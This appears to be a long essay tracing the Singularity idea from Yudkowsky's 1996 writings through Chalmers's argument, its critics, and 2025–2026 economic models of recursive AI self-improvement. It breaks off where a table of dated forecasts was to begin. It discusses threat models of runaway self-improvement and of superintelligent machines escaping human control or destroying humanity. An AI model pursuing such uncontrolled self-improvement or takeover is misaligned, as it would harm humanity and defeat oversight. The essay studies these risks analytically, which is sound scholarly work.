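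Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote his first essay on the Singularity, "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians list, in a message titled *Sites*, that the essay explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay opened with a version of Solomonoff's infinity point in which the first doubling took two years instead of four.

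In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software, which anyone can read and change. Companies would develop it further because it would help their programmers find errors. He set a target of 2010 and would have preferred 2005. These were deadlines rather than the dates he thought most likely. He set them because he expected nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity.

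*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then changed the meaning of Potts's word "Singularitarian". It now meant someone who wanted people to create a greater-than-human intelligence and who worked towards that goal, rather than someone who only believed the forecast. Supporters also had to accept the same fate as the rest of humanity, which excluded anyone who hoped to become superhuman and leave everyone else behind.

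In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Why the Institute stopped hurrying

Yudkowsky had two reasons for haste. About 150,000 people died every day, and he thought superhuman intelligence might end death. He also believed that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He preferred a superintelligence because, unlike a weapon, it could have a conscience.

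At first he was sure that it would have one, and that it would therefore treat people well. By September 1998 he was less confident, and in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he admitted that large parts of his first essay were wrong. He still expected superhuman minds to be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He wanted the Singularity anyway, and wrote that his commitment hardly changed when he varied the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes between 0% and 90%.

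Yudkowsky became more cautious within about eight months of founding the Institute, when he came to think that a machine's designers could influence its aims. The danger of extinction alone had not made him more cautious. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) separated the problem of building a superhuman mind from the problem of making it benevolent. A machine can understand what people value without having any motive to provide it, much as a swindler can understand his victims' hopes. More intelligence would make the machine better at achieving whatever aims it had, so finishing it sooner would not improve those aims.

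An example with invented numbers shows why this matters to the race against nanotechnology. Suppose a hurried project has a 50% chance of producing a benevolent machine, and a careful one takes ten years longer, during which there is a 20% risk that a war destroys humanity. If care makes no difference to the machine's aims, waiting lowers the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 40% (0.8 × 0.5). If care raises the chance of benevolence to 90%, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome to 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Yudkowsky reasoned as in the first case in 1998 and as in the second after 2001.

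The Institute's stated purpose changed accordingly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They still accepted Good's forecast but no longer assumed that the result would be beneficial. This gave them a reason to be careful, but they had no machine on which to test a method for giving it good aims.

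### Joy and Lanier

Two well-known computer scientists published warnings in 2000. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read a proof of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired*, he accepted that computers in 2030 might be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough to build the machines Kurzweil and Moravec described. Unlike them, he expected the result to be a disaster.

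Joy worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, such as an engineered germ or a tiny robot, might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large factories, while the new technologies might need only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause enormous harm. Joy proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous research, and cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

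Yudkowsky's *Principles* opposed such bans, arguing that if democracies stopped developing nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. The disagreement depends on whether anyone could enforce a ban. Joy's own argument weakens his case for one, because inspectors would have great difficulty finding a weapon that a small group could build without rare materials or a large factory. The treaties he cited were also hard to enforce, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing one of them.

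Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted the forecast itself. In "One Half of a Manifesto", he attacked a set of beliefs he called cybernetic totalism, including the beliefs that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that faster computers will suddenly transform life. His main objection was that computers had become vastly faster while programs had become larger, slower and no more reliable. Programmers still could not write very large programs that worked well, or even a dependable operating system, so he saw no reason to expect faster hardware to produce a mind.

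Lanier also warned that people make computers look intelligent by lowering their own standards. For example, a person who arranges his spending to satisfy a simple credit-rating program has adapted to the program without making it more intelligent. He objected to describing technology as if it developed on its own, because this hides the responsibility of the people who make it.

The objection about software was strong against the programs of 2000, which people wrote line by line. Neural networks later avoided much of the problem by learning from data. Lanier's point about responsibility applies whether or not the Singularity happens. Yudkowsky partly agreed with it, since he described the Singularity as something people would have to cause.

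### Summits, a university and their funders

In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped the Singularity would become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires, and it did. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, offered the Institute $100,000 in matching funds in 2006 and gave it more than $1 million in all. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, also donated.

The Institute helped to organize the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006, and held one every year until 2012. Some speakers at the first were not believers, including Hofstadter, who gave his sceptical talk about growth curves, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The meetings also brought researchers together with investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, and Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind, the AI company they founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman. The community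 had come to fear a careless race to build superhuman machines, but it helped to finance one of the main competitors.

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the head of the X Prize Foundation, founded Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research park in California. It was unaccredited and gave no degrees. Geraci (2010) reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Google and several entrepreneurs paid for it, and that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, which lasted nine weeks. It also ran a ten-day course for executives.

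Geraci thinks that teachers and students at Singularity University assumed that business success depends on anticipating the Singularity. The school's own claims were more modest. Diamandis promised to show executives how new technologies might change their companies within five to ten years, and someone could find that useful without accepting the forecast of a Singularity in 2045.

In December 2012 the Institute agreed to transfer the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, and the following month the Institute took its present name. By then the word "Singularity" had become associated with Kurzweil's growth curves, and Yudkowsky had written that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law.

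### The AAAI panel

By 2008 the subject had attracted enough publicity to worry AI researchers. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Margaret Boden, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. None of the forecast's best-known advocates was a member. After some months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering.

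In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They give no argument for this skepticism; the closest they come is remarking that AI researchers themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Disappointing progress is a reason to expect human-level machines to arrive late, but it has no bearing on what such machines would do once they existed.

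The panel was more open-minded in its recommendations than in its conclusion. Some panelists wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion properly and distinguish its types, so that technical work could show how likely each was. The panel also saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected results. For the shorter term, it recommended work on privacy, on programs that can explain their reasoning, and on defences against criminals or hostile governments that used AI. It asked who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm and how people will respond to machines that pretend to have feelings. It also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, but this was premature if nobody had yet defined those outcomes well enough to study them.

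Itamar Arel (2012), in a reply printed with *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, attributed the panel's attitude to disappointment that no breakthrough had come. He warned that dismissing human-level machines might be a historic mistake, and he named deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as a promising approach. Selman, in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist, but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that study back to the panel.

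### The comparison with religion

Critics have often called the Singularity a religious idea. In a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it was the Rapture for nerds. Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, made the comparison in detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in new bodies. He found the same elements in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil, and developed the argument in a 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*.

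| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil, as Geraci reads them |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit the mind and then die |
| What will put it right | God's plan | The evolution of technology |
| The new world | A heavenly kingdom | Cyberspace |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A robot, and later only software |
| The dead | God raises them | Machines simulate them |

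Kurzweil fits the pattern well in some respects. Geraci points out that Kurzweil described his work as a spiritual quest and wrote that the world needed a new religion. But Kurzweil also expected living people to add machines to their brains, which is less like exchanging one body for another. The pattern fits other forecasters worse. Good and Vinge both thought that the result might be human extinction, so their forecasts offered believers little comfort. Yudkowsky, in his *Principles*, offered "life without bound, without end" as a possibility, but insisted that the event was natural and not guaranteed by destiny.

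Geraci was mainly interested in how the belief affects society. He noted that a US congressional committee had discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology, and he argued that religious hopes could influence which research governments fund. His evidence on how far the belief had spread is mixed. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of this kind, but the respondents were volunteers. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these claims before.

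In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray treated Kurzweil as a successor to earlier groups who had tried to defeat death with the help of science. Most of the book concerns two of these groups, English psychical researchers who studied messages from mediums and Bolsheviks who hoped that technology would one day raise the dead. In Gray's view, the expectation that a single event will interrupt and transform history comes from apocalyptic myth, which people who have given up religion often keep without noticing.

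*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argued that people believe in the Singularity on faith, without sufficient argument or evidence. The Bringsjords, a father and son at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, looked for a rationalist case, which would deduce the Singularity from secure premises, and an empiricist case, which would rest on observation, but found neither. In the version they published with Paul Bello in 2012, they pointed out that even the premise that people will build human-level AI is uncertain. The human mind might, for example, be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. They also complained that no advocate had explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence.

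Vinge answered that hardly anything outside mathematics can meet the rationalist standard, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. As an example of the missing difference, he described a machine that passed Turing's test and then ran much faster, which would already be superhuman in a weak sense. His reply deals with the demand for certainty. The empiricist charge is more serious, but it depends on how confident the believer is. Moravec's comparison of the retina with a computer program is evidence, though weak evidence for a date. A person can give the Singularity a 20% chance on such grounds without relying on faith, but being certain of 2045 probably does require it.

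### Resemblance and truth

Geraci makes a good case, at least for Moravec and Kurzweil, that belief in the Singularity resembles a religion in its form and in giving believers hope, a purpose and a community. This resemblance does not show that the belief is false. Geraci wrote that the promises deserve attention "whether or not they are plausible", and the Bringsjords and Bello said that they were not arguing that the Singularity would never happen.

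A theory can resemble a religious belief and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it reminded them of Genesis. Most of them accepted a hot, dense beginning after 1965, when astronomers reported faint radiation left over from it.

The resemblance justifies some caution. People want to escape death whether or not machines can help them, so the number and enthusiasm of believers are little evidence of whether the forecast is correct. A reader should also be suspicious when the predicted date falls within the forecaster's own lifetime. These are reasons to give less weight to a believer's confidence, but the arguments and data still need checking separately.

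Geraci doubts that the prophecy will come true. In *Engineering Prophecies* he observes that predictions of apocalypse in prophetic books have a poor record of coming true, and that the step from a robot that can find its way around to a godlike machine is much larger than the idea's advocates admit. The second reason, which has nothing to do with religion, is the objection Dreyfus made in 1965 when he compared claims of progress in AI to those of a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon.

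## Can self-improvement run away? The argument examined, 2008–2026

Some members of the AAAI panel had wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion properly. The philosopher David Chalmers did so a year later in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which rewrote Good's paragraph as an argument with numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. Economists have since turned the most disputed premise into an equation and are now trying to estimate its terms from what is known about AI companies.

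### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers used AI to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
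4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion is therefore much weaker than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

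He gave two reasons for premise 1. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it. He also argued, as Moravec had, that engineers should be able to find intelligence faster than evolution did.

Premise 2 depends on how people make the first AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot make smarter children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain has the same drawback, because even an exact copy would be no smarter than the original. A program that learns is more promising, because its makers can improve the learning method or train it for longer. Chalmers expected people to find such an extendible method sooner or later, even if they copied a brain first.

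Premise 3 is Good's own step, and Chalmers supported it by induction. Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and that a 10% gain in intelligence always brings at least a 10% gain in the ability to design intelligence. The machine can then build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one (1.1^49 ≈ 107).

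This assumes that a gain in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. If a hundredfold gain in intelligence is enough for superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for 49 successive gains of 10%.

Whether the thesis is true depends on the scale of measurement, as Chalmers acknowledged. Suppose four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a test, a gain of 100% each time. If a researcher reports the base-2 logarithms of the same scores, they become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers asked for a measure that fits people's intuitions about intelligence, but intuition hardly helps us choose between these two scales.

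The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an article for the emerging-technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them by comparison with people. It also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". This version requires an ability, such as programming, that machines can use to build successors with more of it, and a link between that ability and others that people care about.

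Chalmers then listed the ways in which an explosion could fail to happen:

- Structural obstacles prevent the gains from continuing. Intelligence may have a ceiling near the human level, people may be unable to take the first step, or returns may diminish.
- Correlation obstacles confine the gains to one ability. Machines might become much better at programming without becoming better at science or diplomacy.
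- Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. They include wars, shortages of energy or money, and a decision by people or machines not to build the next system.

He took diminishing returns more seriously than the other structural obstacles, and responded by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their ability as designers was small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on decades of work in mathematical logic, and a single large difference between two people does not show that 49 successive gains would each be as productive as the last.

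Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion were motivational. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might prevent the creation of AI more intelligent than humans, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then build it first.

Chalmers's paper attracted 26 commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he had identified as the best target for critics. Later critics challenged the thesis on several grounds.

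### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a brain or program solves problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He doubted that a human brain would survive for long in the body of an octopus. He also pointed out that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and that most people with very high IQs have unremarkable careers. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings soon reaches the limit of what those surroundings allow.

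Yudkowsky replied within weeks. He pointed out that people outperform chimpanzees in a huge range of environments, including many their ancestors never encountered. He concluded that much of the difference must lie in the brain. Chollet's examples are also all individuals. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system, let them communicate, and give them the library that human researchers use, which provides much of the culture that a lone genius lacks.

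Chollet's argument about whole societies was better. Science already improves itself, because discoveries supply the tools for further discoveries. Yet he judged that it advances at a roughly constant pace, even though the number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially. His reasons resemble Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, and he added that large groups have more trouble coordinating.

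Advocates of an intelligence explosion can answer that scientists' brains have stayed the same, so science has never completed the loop that Good described. This weakens the comparison, but it isn't evidence that a completed loop would speed up.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, collected six objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He allowed that machines might surpass people but disputed that their improvement would run away. One objection is that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster still could not play chess. This weakens arguments that rely on faster chips alone, as Solomonoff's series did, but it has less force when the machine being sped up can already do research.

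Walsh also distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. A program can learn to play Go better than anyone without learning anything about designing learning programs. Good's argument avoids this objection because he defined his machine as surpassing people at every intellectual activity, including machine design. The objection still matters for real systems, whose abilities are uneven.

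Walsh also objects, from the theory of computation, that some problems suffer from the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described and others have no general solution on any computer. But an intelligent machine can get by without perfect answers. Nobody has solved chess, yet programs beat every human player. The theory limits how good any designer can be, human or machine, but it does not show that the limit is close to the human level.

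### Why the gains might shrink

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the forecast relies on implausible assumptions about growth. He takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. He thinks a claim this large needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

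Good ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to pick the easiest ones first. Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI makes nine-tenths of a project instantaneous and cannot help with the rest, the project still takes a tenth of the original time. Chips are getting closer to their physical limits, and each new generation costs more to develop.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that huge increases in computing power have produced modest gains in performance. In chess, computing power had to grow exponentially for programs' ratings to rise steadily. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means that the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether the chess record supports Thorstad or his opponents therefore depends, again, on which scale measures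 the ability to design better machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had offered a different defence of the explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied to the problem, divided by "recalcitrance", his term for the difficulty of making further progress. Once a machine does most of the work, the effort and skill applied grow with its intelligence. Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might stay low around the human level, for instance if a single missing insight had been holding back progress. Thorstad maintains that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

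Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom do not establish rapid growth. Chalmers's argument requires the gains to stay proportionate over many generations, and Bostrom's requires difficulty to rise more slowly than ability. Both gave informal reasons for expecting these conditions to hold. But Thorstad's list does not establish slow growth either, because ideas can get steadily harder to find while the supply of researchers grows even faster. The outcome depends on the relative size of these two effects.

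### The returns to research

Economists have a standard way to ask it, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be the quality of software, measured for example by how little computing a program needs to reach a given standard, and let R be research effort. The percentage growth rate of A is then

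g = k·A^(−β)·R^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and it is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's results.

When people do the research, R depends on how many of them employers hire. Once AI does it, better software amounts to more or better researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate varies as

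A^(λ−β)

This is the growth equation from the first section with p = 1 + λ − β, so doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if β is larger. The constant k does not affect which happens.

The table gives one case of each kind. In both, the first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
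|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 6th | 6 | 24 |
| 11th | 3 | 48 |

In the accelerating case, software becomes a thousand times better in just under six years, and the formula reaches infinity in less than eight. In the slowing case, a thousandfold improvement takes about twenty years. That is still an enormous change, so showing that growth would slow does not show that it would be small.

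The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Sceptics often cite this figure, but it doesn't support them as clearly as it seems to. If growth is steady, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, which gives

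λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Chip density that doubles every two years grows by about 35% a year, while an 18-fold rise in research effort over some 43 years is growth of just under 7% a year. The ratio is about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but slowly enough, relative to the progress they brought, that chips able to do their own research in proportion to their density would have improved faster and faster.

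The same calculation for the American economy as a whole gives a ratio of only about a third, so the ratio for one technology can't be assumed to hold for another. These ratios also describe research by people, and applying the formula to AI researchers means assuming that research would get harder for them at the same rate.

### Looking for acceleration in the economy

Other economists looked for evidence in economic growth itself. In a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article on the economics of the Singularity, Hanson divided the past into growth modes, long periods of roughly exponential growth separated by short transitions. When people lived by hunting, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. After the invention of farming, it doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years.

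The change to farming multiplied the growth rate by almost 280, and industry multiplied it by 60. If another transition multiplied it by a factor in the same range, the economy would then double every three weeks to three months. Hanson proposed that machines able to replace human workers could cause such a transition. Labour is the main input that the economy cannot increase quickly, whereas factories could make these machines as fast as they make other goods.

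The two past transitions show that a large, sudden increase in growth is possible, but not that a third is due. Two is a very small sample, and the estimates of prehistoric population are rough. Hanson's modes also differ from the hyperbolic curve that von Foerster fitted to population, because growth in a new mode would be extremely fast but at a constant rate.

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, asked whether the transition had begun. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he worked out what national statistics should look like if it had. Much depends on whether computers can replace other inputs, especially labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly firms switch between inputs when relative prices change.

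If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, firms buy so much more computing that their spending on it, relative to wages, rises by about 2.7%. If the elasticity is 0.8, that ratio falls by about 2.1%, because firms soon have as much computing as their workers can use. If the elasticity stays above 1 while computing keeps getting cheaper, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. The economy can then grow as fast as machines can produce more machines.

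Nordhaus therefore looked for signs such as a rising share of income going to capital and faster growth of productivity and wages. He did not find most of them. The capital share had risen, but so slowly that the Singularity would be about a century away if the trend continued, and he concluded that it was not near.

His data predate the spread of large language models, but later evidence on output looks similar so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Tests of this kind would detect a transition in the economy but could miss one that had begun inside a few AI companies.

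### A loop made only of software

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the British research organization Forethought, asked how far such a company could get by improving its software alone. They suppose that it can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that its stock of computers stays the same from then on. As the AI researchers improve the software, they become more productive and can improve it further.

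The results depend on three estimates:

- When the company first puts the AI researchers to work, software improves 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This is the ratio λ/β, reduced to allow for a fixed supply of computing power. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, to which they give a chance of about 60%.
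- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

In the model, each doubling of software quality multiplies the time needed for the next one by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p falls if researchers get in one another's way. With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, for example, the factor is 0.97. Each doubling takes 3% less time than the last, so software has to become a million times better before progress is twice as fast. Growth of this kind accelerates, but hardly explodes.

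The ceiling weakens it further, because Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount at each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then slows. If the limit were ten billion times the starting point, the acceleration would end after an improvement of less than fiftyfold.

They ran the model many times with parameter values drawn at random from their ranges, and compared the results with recent progress from software and computing power combined.

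| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The 60% figure depends more on the estimated initial speed-up than on any runaway process. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. A constant eightfold speed-up would produce that in nine months without further acceleration. Their estimate of the initial speed-up comes largely from surveys and judgement. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

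### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

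The dispute is again about the elasticity of substitution, this time between researchers and computing power. The next table shows how much research a company gets if it multiplies its researchers but keeps its computing power fixed, assuming the two inputs are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
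| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

An elasticity of 0.5 would stop a software explosion almost at once, because even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the company's output. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1. They mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

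In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the mix of staff and computing changed with their relative price. One version of their analysis gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let researchers replace computers easily. Another version, which allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models of the day, gave a figure close to zero.

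The two results lead to opposite forecasts, and four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between them. The choice depends on whether discoveries made with small models also work in large ones. Work by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that many discoveries matter mainly at large scale. Gundlach's group estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a model by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest. If better algorithms help only in ever larger models, a company with a fixed stock of computers will eventually stop improving, however good its researchers are.

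Another possible reading is that companies had little reason to look for algorithms that work well in small models, because they have been building larger ones every year. AI researchers short of computing power might look for such algorithms and find some.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

*Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, appeared in September 2026. The paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use the phrase for anything from slight feedback to complete automation. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say they instead ask whether feedback is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no more people or computers.

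The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, λ/β
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable
- the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing for experiments, which gives a return of 1. They define capability as e raised to the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. On this scale, capability grows as about the 6.5th power of algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

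The product therefore exceeds 1 if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Nobody has measured this middle number properly. To estimate it roughly, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), below the 15% threshold. On these figures, the strength of the feedback loop is a little under 0.6, and it would need to be 1.

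Small changes to the inputs can change this result substantially. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and they note that engineers' work is only part of research. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as in one estimate they cite, a fourfold gain in the work people do raises total research effort by about 3% a point. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to between 7% and 8%, which 9% would exceed.

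The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the current figure would be 19% a point, well above even the higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's note describes the calibration as "very loose".

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines the strength of the feedback and the rate at which research gets harder into a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When this number is above a critical value, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing the number, just as k does in the equation for software. Progress could therefore be rapid without a runaway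 loop, and a loop could pass the critical value before anyone noticed an acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. If a piece of code already achieves half the performance a chip allows, AI can at most double it. Once AI has made that gain, progress depends on the parts of the work that AI does not yet improve.

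They also think an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers, than in the broad range of abilities the economy uses. This is a modern form of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. Machines might become very good at shortening training runs while making little difference to medicine or construction. But they might also discover how to learn from very few examples, and the gains would then spread to other fields.

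Money creates further loops, because more capable AI earns more and companies spend the earnings on chips and data for the next model. These loops add to the one in software, so a software loop of strength 0.6 could be part of an accelerating system if the others contributed more than 0.4. Nobody has yet estimated their strength well, and they work more slowly because companies have to build factories and power stations.

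Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers counted deliberate prevention among his defeaters but doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. A delay of ten or twenty years would hardly affect his conclusion, which allows for centuries, but it would make most forecasts that name a year wrong.

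## How the dated forecasts have fared

Many of the years forecasters named have passed. The table lists the main dated forecasts made between 1950 and 2005. "Open" means the deadline is still in the future.

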